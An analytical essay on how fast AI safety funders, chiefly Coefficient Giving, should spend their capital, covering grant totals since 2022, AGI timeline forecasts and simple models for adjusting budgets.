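There is a 34% chance that AI arrives within three years, in which case the five-year plan wastes the least money, though it still leaves $441 million unspent. There is a 19% chance that AI takes more than twelve years, in which case the five-year fund will have had nothing to spend for seven years by year 12. The plans spend almost the same total by year 12, but the fixed-share fund still has $290 million left because it kept more of its money invested for longer.

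If safety research follows the x^0.3 curve and AI arrives after three years, the fixed share will have spent 38% less than the five-year plan but produced only 13% less work. If AI has not arrived after twelve years, the fixed share will have produced 82% more. Averaged over all possible arrival dates, the five-year plan produces about a third less useful work than the fixed share.

A reserve prevents nearly all of this loss. With $250 million held back, the expected amount of useful work is within 2% of the fixed share's, and even a $100 million reserve reduces the loss to 7%. These figures probably make small reserves look better than they are, because the curve treats the fund as the only one paying for the work and so places a very high value on the first few million dollars a year. If other funders will still be active in year six, running out does less harm.

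The fund could also keep the five-year plan but redo it every year. With the median always five years away, it would spend 24.4% of its remaining capital each year and never spend everything. It would do only 2% less useful work than it would by spending the fixed share. The original five-year plan does worse because the fund sticks to the original date after learning that AI hasn't arrived.

But a foundation that moves its date every year loses much of the benefit of having one. Gates hoped that a fixed date would help partners plan, and Atlantic was slow to act even when its date couldn't move. Grantees could prepare for the fixed share, under which total grants fall by about 10% a year for as long as AI doesn't arrive. The plan with a reserve would be harder for them, because total grants drop from $183 million in year five to $59 million in year six. Atlantic's grantees struggled to replace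 lost income even with years of warning, so a fund with a reserve should start reducing its grants before year five, or hold back more than a quarter of its money.

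## How have AI safety funders changed their spending since 2022?

AI safety funders give far more than they did in 2022. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about twelve times the $80 million that Cook and Corlouer counted for 2021. Its donors have also become much richer, so the growth in grants may not mean they are giving a larger share of their wealth.

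| Year | Coefficient Giving, all causes | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Technical AI safety research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $400 million | About $80 million | No total published |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | No total published | No total published |
| 2023 | Over $750 million | No total published | No total published |
| 2024 | Over $640 million | $168 million | $46 million |
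| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | About $2 billion expected | Over $1 billion expected | No total published |

The $80 million comes from outside Coefficient Giving and may cover different grants from the later figures in its column.

### The crash of 2022

At the start of 2022, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, planned to double its giving that year and triple it by 2025. Berger explains in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that it changed the plan halfway through the year because a falling stock market had shrunk its available assets. It gave over $650 million instead of about $800 million. GiveWell's charities received $350 million instead of the $500 million Open Philanthropy had tentatively set aside for them.

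By the end of the year the assets had lost about half their value. Much of the loss came from Meta shares, which Dustin Moskovitz owned as a co-founder of Facebook, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). The collapse of FTX in November removed another large funder of the field. Open Philanthropy then paused most new commitments in its "longtermist" areas: AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community.

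The pause lasted until about the end of December. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how staff set a new standard for grants. They ranked nearly every longtermist grant of the previous 18 months, then looked at how far down the list different budgets would reach. About 40% of the money granted would have met the new standard outright, and another 30% would have met it under certain conditions.

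To set the budget, they calculated the yearly spending that would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return, a fund can spend about 8% of its opening capital every year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. These figures come from the level-payment formula, which also suits a foundation with a closing date. Spending under the new standard could roughly double before it reached the 20-year rate, so the planned rate was about 4%.

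AI timelines don't appear in this calculation. Karnofsky thought that in theory a funder should compare the value of today's grants with that of future ones. He had tried this himself and seen several other attempts, but none had produced advice he trusted enough to follow over his informal judgement.

Open Philanthropy's total giving rose again in 2023, but its grants for catastrophic risks hardly increased, and it concentrated on hiring. It published no separate total for AI spending in 2022 or 2023. Longtermist areas had received about 30% of all its funding through 2022. If that share held for 2022 alone, these areas received about $195 million that year, and only part of that went to AI safety.

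### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Open Philanthropy's total giving dipped in 2024, to the "$640m+" listed on its *Partner With Us* page. AI safety, security and fieldbuilding received $168 million, less than a third of which went to technical research. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called this rate of spending "too slow". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier technical grants. He also thought the organisation had been slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive.

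Coefficient Giving caught up quickly in 2025. Early that year, it asked for research proposals, planning to spend at least $40 million on them. By the end of the year, it had given $157 million to technical safety through more than 200 grants, more than three times the 2024 figure. The rest of its AI safety portfolio grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

The increase in 2026 was less predictable. In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would put their time into starting organisations that could use large sums in 2027 and 2028. By autumn, AI giving was on course to nearly triple. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

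Three new grants total about $300 million, or 30% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. The largest AI safety grant it has ever made is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will get more than $70 million over two years. It had already received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The third grant is a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI.

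Funders also make decisions faster. Twelve days after his first conversation with Coefficient Giving, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

### The reasons Coefficient Giving gives

Coefficient Giving lists shorter timelines first. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience with the tools. But this person is uncertain about the dates and thinks most of the grants would be worth making even if transformative AI took much longer.

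Coefficient Giving's second reason is that money may soon come from new donors, and it wants the field to be large and sturdy enough to use that money well. Its third reason is that organisations need time to grow, which would matter even if no new donors appeared.

Timelines have also changed how Coefficient Giving organises its staff. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. In March 2026 she was still recruiting and sorting through possible projects. The other AI teams each cover a subject, such as technical research or policy, and hedge across different arrival dates. Coefficient Giving hasn't published a separate budget for Zabel's team, so it is unclear how much it is spending on preparing for short timelines.

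### Who else grew?

Comparable figures for other funders mostly start in 2025. Some are plans or half-year totals.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Its own count of commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Up |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $177 million from January to June | Money it directs, mostly for other donors; from a staff member's post (2025) and the running total on its website (2026) | Up |
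| OpenAI Foundation | None | $130 million by midsummer | Grants it has announced; its "AI resilience" work also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people | New |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million planned | Plan from a job advertisement; may include animal welfare and other causes | Up |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million planned | Grants from its funding rounds, mostly for AI risk; plan from its own announcement | Flat |
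| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million planned | Grants from a new fund that pools several donors' money | New |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million | Grants for AI safety research; the 2026 figure is an estimate | Up |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $10 million | No plan published | A third of the $30 million it raised over three years; it hasn't reported what it spent | Unclear |
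| Manifund | $6 million | $3 million from January to June | Grants made through its platform, including some from other funders | Flat |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $3 million | Distributing its remaining money | An estimate, since the fund has published no recent payout report | Down |

Longview, which advises wealthy donors, more than doubled its total in 2025, from what must have been less than $30 million in 2024. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems, plans to more than triple its giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, has stayed at about the same level. The Long-Term Future Fund pays out less than it used to.

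If the half-year totals double by December, the table adds up to about $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 70% to 56%, even though its AI safety commitments would nearly triple. Both sums are somewhat too high because some dollars appear in the table twice.

### Why published totals disagree

Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety was $157 million, $351 million or about $400 million, depending on what is counted. The $157 million figure covers only technical research. The $351 million figure adds security and fieldbuilding, which includes training new researchers. The figure of about $400 million is the sum of public grants from the two Coefficient Giving funds that do the most AI work, one of which also supports other work on catastrophic risks.

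In October 2025, Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says that nearly all the money still goes towards preventing catastrophes, but that the programme may also fund work on AI's benefits and will probably broaden. The programme's total spending could therefore grow without any increase in safety work.

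Adding up public grants can also understate spending. Berger notes that the public database generally leaves out money that Coefficient Giving directs for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of its funds in 2024 and about a fifth, or over $200 million, in 2025.

Funders also commit money to multi-year grants before they pay it out. If Coefficient Giving paid half of each year's AI safety commitments in the same year and half in the next, it would pay out about $675 million in 2026, about a third less than the headline figure of $1 billion.

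Money is counted twice when one funder gives to another and both report it. Lightcone Commons gets its money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, so its $20 million may already be in their totals. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Longview's figure is the hardest to interpret, because a donor who follows its advice may report the same gift. These overlaps matter much more for the smaller funders than for the field's total.

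### Did the spending rate rise?

The best public record of Good Ventures' money is its foundation's tax filings, which ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page collects up to June 2024. The filings cover payments to all causes.

| Year to June | Paid out | Assets at the start of the year | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $168 million | $3.3 billion | 5.0% |
| 2022 | $344 million | $4.4 billion | 7.8% |
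| 2023 | $338 million | $4.0 billion | 8.4% |
| 2024 | $377 million | $5.9 billion | 6.4% |
| 2025 | $294 million | $7.9 billion | 3.7% |

The payments in the last row come from the *Good Ventures Foundation* page on Kindora, a commercial database that labels the filing 2026, though it almost certainly covers the year to June 2025. The foundation's net assets in June 2024, plus the income and minus the expenses in the later filing, come to $10.0 billion, close to the $10.1 billion of assets that Kindora lists. Kindora's figure for giving may leave out running costs, but even if all $369 million of expenses counted as giving, the rate would be only 4.7%.

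The foundation's spending rate fell by roughly half between 2023 and 2025, mainly because Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were adding money much faster than the foundation paid it out. In the two years to June 2024, it received $2.7 billion in contributions and paid out $715 million.

Coefficient Giving reported over $750 million of giving for 2023, about twice what the foundation paid out in either tax year that overlaps 2023. Some of the difference must be commitments the foundation paid later, and some probably came from the couple's other accounts or other donors.

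A better measure would compare total giving with the total capital behind it, but that capital is hard to estimate. Cook and Corlouer used $17.8 billion, which is reasonable to treat as the figure for the end of 2021. Berger reports that available assets then fell by about half and had recovered to about 25% below their starting level by March 2024. Fortune estimated the couple's wealth at $20 billion in 2025.

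The couple's Anthropic shares are the biggest unknown. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that the stake would be worth billions of dollars, but that the couple's spokesman wouldn't name the nonprofit that now holds it. It is unclear whether Fortune's $20 billion includes the shares, so the table's 2026 range allows for another $10 billion.

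| Year | Given to all causes by the main donors | Capital | Spending rate | AI safety commitments as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $400 million | $17.8 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 2022 | $650 million | $17.8 billion | 3.7% | Unknown |
| 2023 | $750 million | $8.9 billion | 8.4% | Unknown |
| 2024 | $540 million | $13.4 billion | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | $800 million | $20 billion | 4.0% | 1.8% |
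| 2026 | $1.6–2.0 billion | $20–30 billion | 5–10% | 3.3–5.0% |

The giving figures from 2024 onwards exclude other donors' estimated contributions, taken to be a fifth of giving in 2026. The last column includes those contributions because Coefficient Giving doesn't break down its AI total by donor.

Any single rate in the table could be wrong by a factor of two, because estimates of a funder's wealth can differ by that much. The forum post *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* quotes a November 2022 remark by Moskovitz that Forbes put his wealth at about half of Bloomberg's figure. The two figures differed even though his main holding was a listed company, whose share price is public.

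The spending rate for all causes more than doubled in 2023, mainly because the capital available for giving halved. Giving itself rose by 15%, so hardly any of the increase came from a decision to spend faster. When the capital recovered, the rate fell back to about 4%. It has probably risen again in 2026, this time because giving has more than doubled.

For AI safety, the increase is much clearer. Cook and Corlouer's 3% spending rate for 2021 counted only a sixth of Coefficient Giving's capital. If half of that capital was meant for AI risk, the rate was 0.9%. The 2026 rate is 20–30% if a sixth is counted and 7–10% if half is. Under either assumption, the rate is roughly seven to eleven times as high as in 2021.

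The lower range of 7–10% is now more plausible, because a funder is unlikely to set aside only a sixth of its capital for a cause that receives around two-fifths of its grants. Counting estimated payments rather than commitments reduces the range to about 5–7%, still well above the old 1–3%.

Few other funders have a spending rate that outsiders can calculate. Longview and Manifund mostly pass on other people's money and have no large endowment. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $1 billion for 2026, and only part of that money will go to AI safety. The full $1 billion is less than 0.5% of the foundation's roughly $220 billion stake in OpenAI. The foundation has by far the most capital of any AI safety funder and one of the lowest spending rates, although it has only just started and its stake is hard to sell.

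### Shorter timelines or richer donors?

From 2024 to 2026, Coefficient Giving's capital grew about 1.5-fold, or 2.2-fold with the extra $10 billion of Anthropic shares. If it had kept the same spending rate and given AI safety the same portion of its spending, the field would get $250–380 million this year instead of over $1 billion. The wealth its main donors already have therefore accounts for only about 10–25% of the increase.

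The rest comes from spending faster on everything and from giving AI safety a larger share. That share was 26% in 2024. This year Coefficient Giving's commitments include over $1 billion for AI safety, $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and more than $150 million for biosecurity. If its other causes get the same $355 million or so as in 2024, the total is about $2.5 billion and AI safety's share is about 40%. (Smith's figure of $2 billion for the year is lower, perhaps because it was an earlier forecast or counts money paid out.)

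Spending on all causes has probably sped up more because of money than because of AI timelines. Coefficient Giving directed $87 million to GiveWell's charities in 2024, and its commitment to them is now more than eleven times that, compared with a sixfold increase for AI safety. Biosecurity commitments have also grown at least fivefold since 2024, from $30 million. The GiveWell increase was due mainly to expected new donors and secondarily to timelines.

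AI timelines are even less necessary to explain the earlier growth. Before the crash, Open Philanthropy planned to triple its 2021 total by 2025, which would have been about $1.2 billion. It gave a little over $1 billion that year. Moskovitz and Tuna also want to give away their fortune while they are alive, which would have required much higher spending whatever they thought about AI.

Timelines better explain AI safety's growing share, though that shift had other causes too. Since 2021 the commitments to AI safety have grown about twelvefold, while those to GiveWell's charities have grown from $300 million to $1 billion. When Berger announced a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks, he gave the loss of FTX's money as one reason. His organisation had expected FTX to give tens of billions of dollars, and FTX's collapse more than halved the funding expected for the field, which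 made each remaining dollar more valuable. He also wrote that continued AI progress had led him to expect more transformative outcomes, which is closer to a change in his view of how much AI matters than of when it will arrive.

The timing of these changes also fits both explanations. In March 2025 Berger called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because timelines seemed to have shortened. A year later Good Ventures was eager to speed up. The largest increase then came in the months when AI was advancing quickly and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

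Shorter timelines probably explain much of the money that moved towards AI safety from 2025 onwards, and some of the haste in granting it. The increase would have been much smaller without richer donors and the expectation of more. Shorter timelines don't lead every funder to spend more, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund had access to the same forecasts and kept its giving about level.

Coefficient Giving's spending is also still slow for a funder that takes very short timelines seriously. Berger writes that, without clear data, it assumes logarithmic returns. Under that assumption, the simplest model sets the spending rate at the discount rate plus the hazard rate of AI arrival. With a 2% discount rate, the 4% planned in early 2023 fits a median arrival date about 35 years away, and 7–10% fits one about 9 to 14 years away. A median of five years would require about 16%. Either Coefficient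 Giving gives considerable weight to later dates or something other than its forecast is limiting its spending. It names staff time as its main constraint.

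## How far must a forecast move before spending should change?

Coefficient Giving lists shorter timelines first among its reasons for spending more on AI safety in 2026. Forecasts of AI's arrival have moved by many years since 2022, but not always in the same direction. So a funder that reset its budget after every new forecast would sometimes have to reverse the change within months.

### Forecasts since 2022

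On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can predict when the first "general AI" system will be announced. At the end of October 2022, the median prediction was 2040, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). The later medians in this table come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The last column uses the constant-hazard formula for safety work, assuming a 7% return.

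| Date of forecast | Median arrival | Years away | Best spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2040 | 17.7 | 3% |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7.0 | 11% |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 | 16% |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | 10% |
| June 2026 | February 2033 | 6.7 | 12% |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 | About 4.2 | 20–21% |

The median arrival date in Metaculus's October forecast was more than three years later than in its February 2025 forecast. A funder that followed every row of the table would have raised its spending rate from 11% to 16%, cut it to 10% and then doubled it, in under two years. The newest forecast is also very spread out, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036.

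Metaculus also has an easier question about when "weakly general" AI will arrive, meaning a single system that can pass tests such as exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The median forecast was 2028 in October 2022, and in 2023 the AI news site The Decoder reported a median of January 2026. That date passed, and in June 2026 the median was June 2028. The newest median is September 2027, close to the October 2022 forecast despite four years of AI progress.

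The AI Futures Project publishes its members' forecasts of when AGI will arrive and their reasons for them. Eli Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists his and Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
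|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Group forecast: 35–65% chance before 2028 | Group forecast: 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Both men moved their forecast dates later by about three years during 2025. Lifland did so partly because of corrections to the group's forecasting model. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, after AI coding agents improved faster than its members had expected.

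The sharp change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The forecasters all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

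Other forecasters expect AGI much later. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century moves the experts' median to the late 2050s. The survey ended in May, six months before METR's estimate.

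Part of this disagreement is about definitions. The institute's experts were predicting when most of their panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk job. AI could transform the world before meeting all those conditions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates six events that people call "timelines", including the arrival of a capability, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. A safety funder mainly needs to forecast that point, because its money stops helping then.

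The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made this explicit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). A funder has to adjust for the chance of a slowdown. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent this, the funder should use 37.5% (50% × 75%).

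### Why a forecaster can't expect to keep moving one way

A well-calibrated forecaster, whose 30% predictions come true 30% of the time, can't expect forecast dates for AGI to keep getting earlier just because they mostly have for four years. If she expects next year's evidence to raise her probability of AGI by 2030 from 30% to 40% on average, she should already be at 40%.

She can still think a rise is more likely than a fall. Cook gives the example of someone with 60% credence in short timelines who sees a one-half chance of rising to 80%, a one-quarter chance of staying at 60% and a one-quarter chance of dropping to 20%. The average is still 60%, because the fall is half as likely as the rise but twice as large.

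This rule applies to probabilities, but a median date can behave differently. Under a constant hazard rate, the median moves a year later for every year in which AI doesn't arrive, so a calibrated forecaster's median should often move later when nothing happens. The constant-hazard spending rate already accounts for this.

A funder should therefore respond fully to what it believes today. If it moves its budget only halfway because forecasts often reverse, it counts the chance of a reversal twice, since its belief already includes that chance. (The cost of changing a budget is a separate reason for moving slowly.)

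A funder also shouldn't extrapolate the trend in forecasts and spend as if its own forecast had already moved further. Between October 2022 and December 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved about eight years earlier. A funder that extrapolated that trend would have expected AGI by around the middle of 2026, but in June 2026 the median forecast was February 2033.

Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and AI company leaders slightly faster. For example, the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with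 80% reliability, but METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

A funder that finds this convincing should shorten its timeline immediately, rather than keep the old one and schedule budget increases for later. It is less clear how far to shorten it, because eighteen months is a short record and predicting the next benchmark score is a different task from predicting when AGI arrives. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of experts and found that all of them had shortened their estimates and that none seemed especially reliable.

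### What accurate timelines are worth

In December 2022, Cook used the detailed spending model he had built with Corlouer to estimate the value of better timeline forecasts. He combined a short forecast with a median of 2027 and a medium one from Metaculus with a median of 2039. A funder that gives them equal credence has a median of 2030 and puts a quarter of the probability after 2041.

The computer finds the best spending schedule for each level of credence. Cook then supposes that the funder changes its mind, and compares its old schedule with the new best one, judging both by the new belief. The difference is what the funder gains by changing its spending.

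For a problem of medium difficulty, going from near certainty in one forecast to near certainty in the other raised the discounted chance of success by a relative 20% or 35%, depending on the direction. The alternate model, which covers people and skills as well as money, gave relative gains of 18% and 45%. Changes in credence of less than ten percentage points produced almost no gain.

Cook's post is inconsistent about which change in timelines leads to the larger gain. Its summary gives a gain of 40% for a funder that switches from medium to short timelines and 20% for the reverse. But its analysis finds larger gains for funders that start out very confident in short timelines, especially if they are mistaken and the problem is hard.

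The constant-hazard formula supports the analysis, but only weakly, because it leaves out influence and the S-curve. In December 2022 the median arrival dates in the short and medium forecasts were about 4.5 and 16.5 years away. With a 7% return and a 2% discount rate, the best spending rates for these forecasts are 22% and 6%. A funder that has been spending 22% and learns that the medium forecast is right does 23% more useful work by switching to 6%. One that has been spending 6% and learns that the short forecast is right does 16% more by switching to 22%. Spending too fast is the worse mistake because it leaves a long future unfunded, and that future contains most of the work the money could have paid for.

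Cook concluded that work on timelines is most valuable for people who are already convinced that AI is coming soon, particularly if they are giving up training or savings to act now. In 2022 he also thought that funders should speed up whichever forecast was right. That is less clear now, because Coefficient Giving may be committing 7–10% to AI safety each year, which is above the 6% in this example but well below the 22%. Whether it should speed up therefore depends on which timeline it uses.

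### How much does the wrong spending rate cost?

Suppose a fund spends k times its best rate every year until AI arrives. With a constant hazard and research that grows with spending to the power of 0.3, its expected useful work, as a share of the most it could have achieved, is:

share = k^0.3/(0.7 + 0.3k)

The top of the fraction is the effect of a larger or smaller budget on each year's research, and the bottom is the effect of using up the capital faster or slower. For a $1 billion fund with a five-year median, the best rate is 16.8%:

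| Spending rate | Compared with the best rate | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | One quarter | 15% |
| 8.4% | Half | 4.4% |
| 13.4% | 20% lower | 0.5% |
| 16.8% | The same | None |
| 20.2% | 20% higher | 0.4% |
| 33.6% | Double | 5.3% |
| 67.2% | Four times | 20% |

Starting from the best schedule, moving one dollar from one year to another loses almost nothing, because a dollar does about as much good in either year. As the fund moves more, a dollar becomes worth more in the year it takes money from and less in the year it adds money to, so each further dollar moved loses more. Near the best spending rate, doubling the gap between the fund's rate and the best one therefore roughly quadruples the loss.

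Losing 1% of useful work is as bad as losing about 3.3% of the fund's capital, or $33 million, because useful work grows much more slowly than capital.

The values in the middle of the table barely differ, which explains why adjusting spending for small changes in credence gained so little in Cook's study. In the simple model with his two medians, raising the credence in the short forecast from 50% to 60% increases the best fixed spending rate from 7.7% to 8.6%. A funder that ignores the change loses about 0.1% of its useful work.

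### How large a move is large enough?

A funder could decide to leave its spending rate alone until the error costs it 1% of its useful work. It would then act when its current rate falls below about 73% of the new best rate or rises above 135% of it. In terms of the median arrival date, with a 7% return, that means:

| Median behind the current rate | Spend faster if the median falls below | Spend more slowly if it rises above |
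|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 17.5 years | 22.3 years |
| 10 years | 8.0 years | 12.2 years |
| 5 years | 3.8 years | 6.4 years |

With a five-year median, a change of little more than a year is enough to reach the 1% threshold. That threshold is arbitrary, though, and a funder that finds budget changes expensive should choose a higher one.

The Metaculus record suggests that a 1% threshold is too low for a funder that relies on a single published median. Following the rule, the funder would have set a new rate after four of the five changes in the first table, including the rise in early 2025 and the cut that October. A funder that waited until its best rate had doubled or halved would have acted only on the first change, although the newest forecast is close to triggering a second. By waiting, it would lose up to about 5% of its useful work while its rate is wrong.

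A better rule uses the funder's own belief, which will usually combine several forecasts. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to a forecast with a four-year median and one with a thirty-year median, roughly like those of Metaculus and the expert panel. With a 7% return and a 2% discount rate, it should start by spending 6.7% of its capital a year. If the shorter median drops from four years to two, the starting rate rises only to 7.5%, because the funder is saving most of its money for the thirty-year case. If the funder then raises its weight on the two-year forecast from 50% to 75%, the starting rate rises to 15%.

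For a funder with mixed views, then, November's update matters mainly for how much more it should now trust people with short timelines. METR's estimate is a good reason to trust them more, since it came from evidence about AI's effect on research inside a leading company. But the AI Futures Project also failed to predict that estimate, which is a reason for caution about the group's new dates. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

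A funder can also wait to see whether a new forecast holds up. If its best spending rate has doubled from 8.4% to 16.8%, it loses about 0.6% of its useful work by staying at the old rate for one more year, and 4.4% by never switching. Waiting makes sense if the year is likely to bring evidence that could change the decision, but not if the funder is just getting used to the idea.

Coefficient Giving attributed its 2026 increase to a changed outlook rather than to a rule set in advance. Dickens recalculates on a schedule, before each donation, rather than waiting for a trigger. A funder that used a trigger would need to specify the event being forecast, which forecasts count and how large a change matters, because otherwise it could always find one forecast that moved and another that didn't. It should also keep some money in case AI arrives late. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs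 more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

### How much time should go into forecasting?

Forecasting takes time from other work. Cook compared the two in a toy model that he called "highly flawed", and a simpler version shows the rough scale of the tradeoff. Suppose a researcher has five years left before AI arrives, and better timeline estimates would make the remaining work 20% more productive. Studying timelines is then worthwhile if it takes less than ten months. But most study won't change the researcher's plans that much. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of producing that gain, the limit is about five weeks.

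A study with a one-in-ten chance of revealing that the best spending rate is twice the current one increases expected useful work by about 0.4%, which is worth roughly 1.5% of a fund's capital. A $1 billion fund could therefore pay up to $15 million for the study, far more than a small forecasting team costs. A donor with $1 million could pay only $15,000, and would do better to read the forecasts that others publish for free. Even the large fund should pay only for what a study adds to those public forecasts.

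Forecasting takes more staff time if grantmakers have to do it themselves, and Coefficient Giving names staff time as its main constraint. Grantmakers also need that time to study uncertainties other than timelines. The value of money after AI arrives can matter as much as the arrival date, and far fewer people publish forecasts of it.

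## Is it better to raise spending steadily or in steps?

A larger budget means finding and checking more grants, and grantees have to hire people who may lose their jobs if the money stops. Without these difficulties, a funder would have no reason to change its budget gradually. It would move to the best level as soon as its beliefs changed, and move again if they changed back. A funder has to weigh these difficulties against what it loses by spending too little in the meantime.

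Suppose a funder spends $100 million a year and concludes that it should spend $400 million. Whether it should raise spending all at once or gradually depends on how the cost of a budget change grows with the size of the change.

### When big changes cost disproportionately more

Economists often assume that the cost of adjusting to a change rises with the square of its size. Adjusting to a $300 million budget increase in one year then costs nine times as much as adjusting to a $100 million increase, so three yearly increases of $100 million cost a third as much in total as one jump. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) apply this idea to research and argue that building five new laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one.

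Moving slowly has a cost too, because the funder stays below its target for longer. Let a be the yearly cost per squared unit of the gap between actual and best spending, and c the cost per squared unit of change. On the best path, the funder closes the same share of the remaining gap every year. The share left over after each year, λ, satisfies:

λ + 1/λ = 2 + a/c

If the penalty for being off target is half the penalty for changing spending, a/c and λ are both ½. The $300 million gap then halves every year, so spending rises from $100 million to $250 million, $325 million and $362 million.

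On this path, the last million dollars of the first year's increase adds as much cost as it saves. The added cost is proportional to the size of that increase, 150. The savings, on the same scale, are 75 from a smaller gap in the first year and 75 from a smaller increase in the second.

| Cost of being off target, relative to cost of changing (a/c) | Share of the gap closed each year | Spending in years 1, 2 and 3 |
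|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | $181 million, $240 million, $283 million |
| 0.5 | 50% | $250 million, $325 million, $362 million |
| 2 | 73% | $320 million, $378 million, $394 million |

Suppose a $100 million change in spending carries a penalty of one unit, and a $100 million gap carries a penalty of half a unit a year. Jumping straight to $400 million then carries a total penalty of 9 units, while the halving path carries 4.5, counting both the changes and the gaps. Staying at $100 million adds 4.5 units every year, so a one-year delay adds as much as the whole halving path.

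Under the same model, a funder has reason to raise spending before the best level rises. If it knows that $100 million is the best level this year but $400 million will be from next year on, it should spend $175 million this year, $288 million next year and $344 million the year after. Some grantmakers are reportedly raising their budgets now so that spending will jump less when AI company fortunes arrive.

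### When every change has a fixed cost

Some costs of changing a budget don't depend on the size of the change. A funder that revises its standard for grants has to reassess its past grants whether its budget grows by a third or triples. If each change has a fixed cost, small steps are the most expensive way to grow, because the funder pays that cost every time. It should leave the budget alone until it is far from the target, then move it all the way there.

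Let g be the gap and T the number of years before the money stops mattering. Staying put costs a·g² a year, so the funder should act when:

a·g²·T > F

With the units used above and a fixed cost of 5 units, a jump is worthwhile only if the gap exceeds $100 million with ten years left, $141 million with five, $224 million with two and $316 million with one. A funder with a gap of $300 million should therefore jump with two years left, but not with one.

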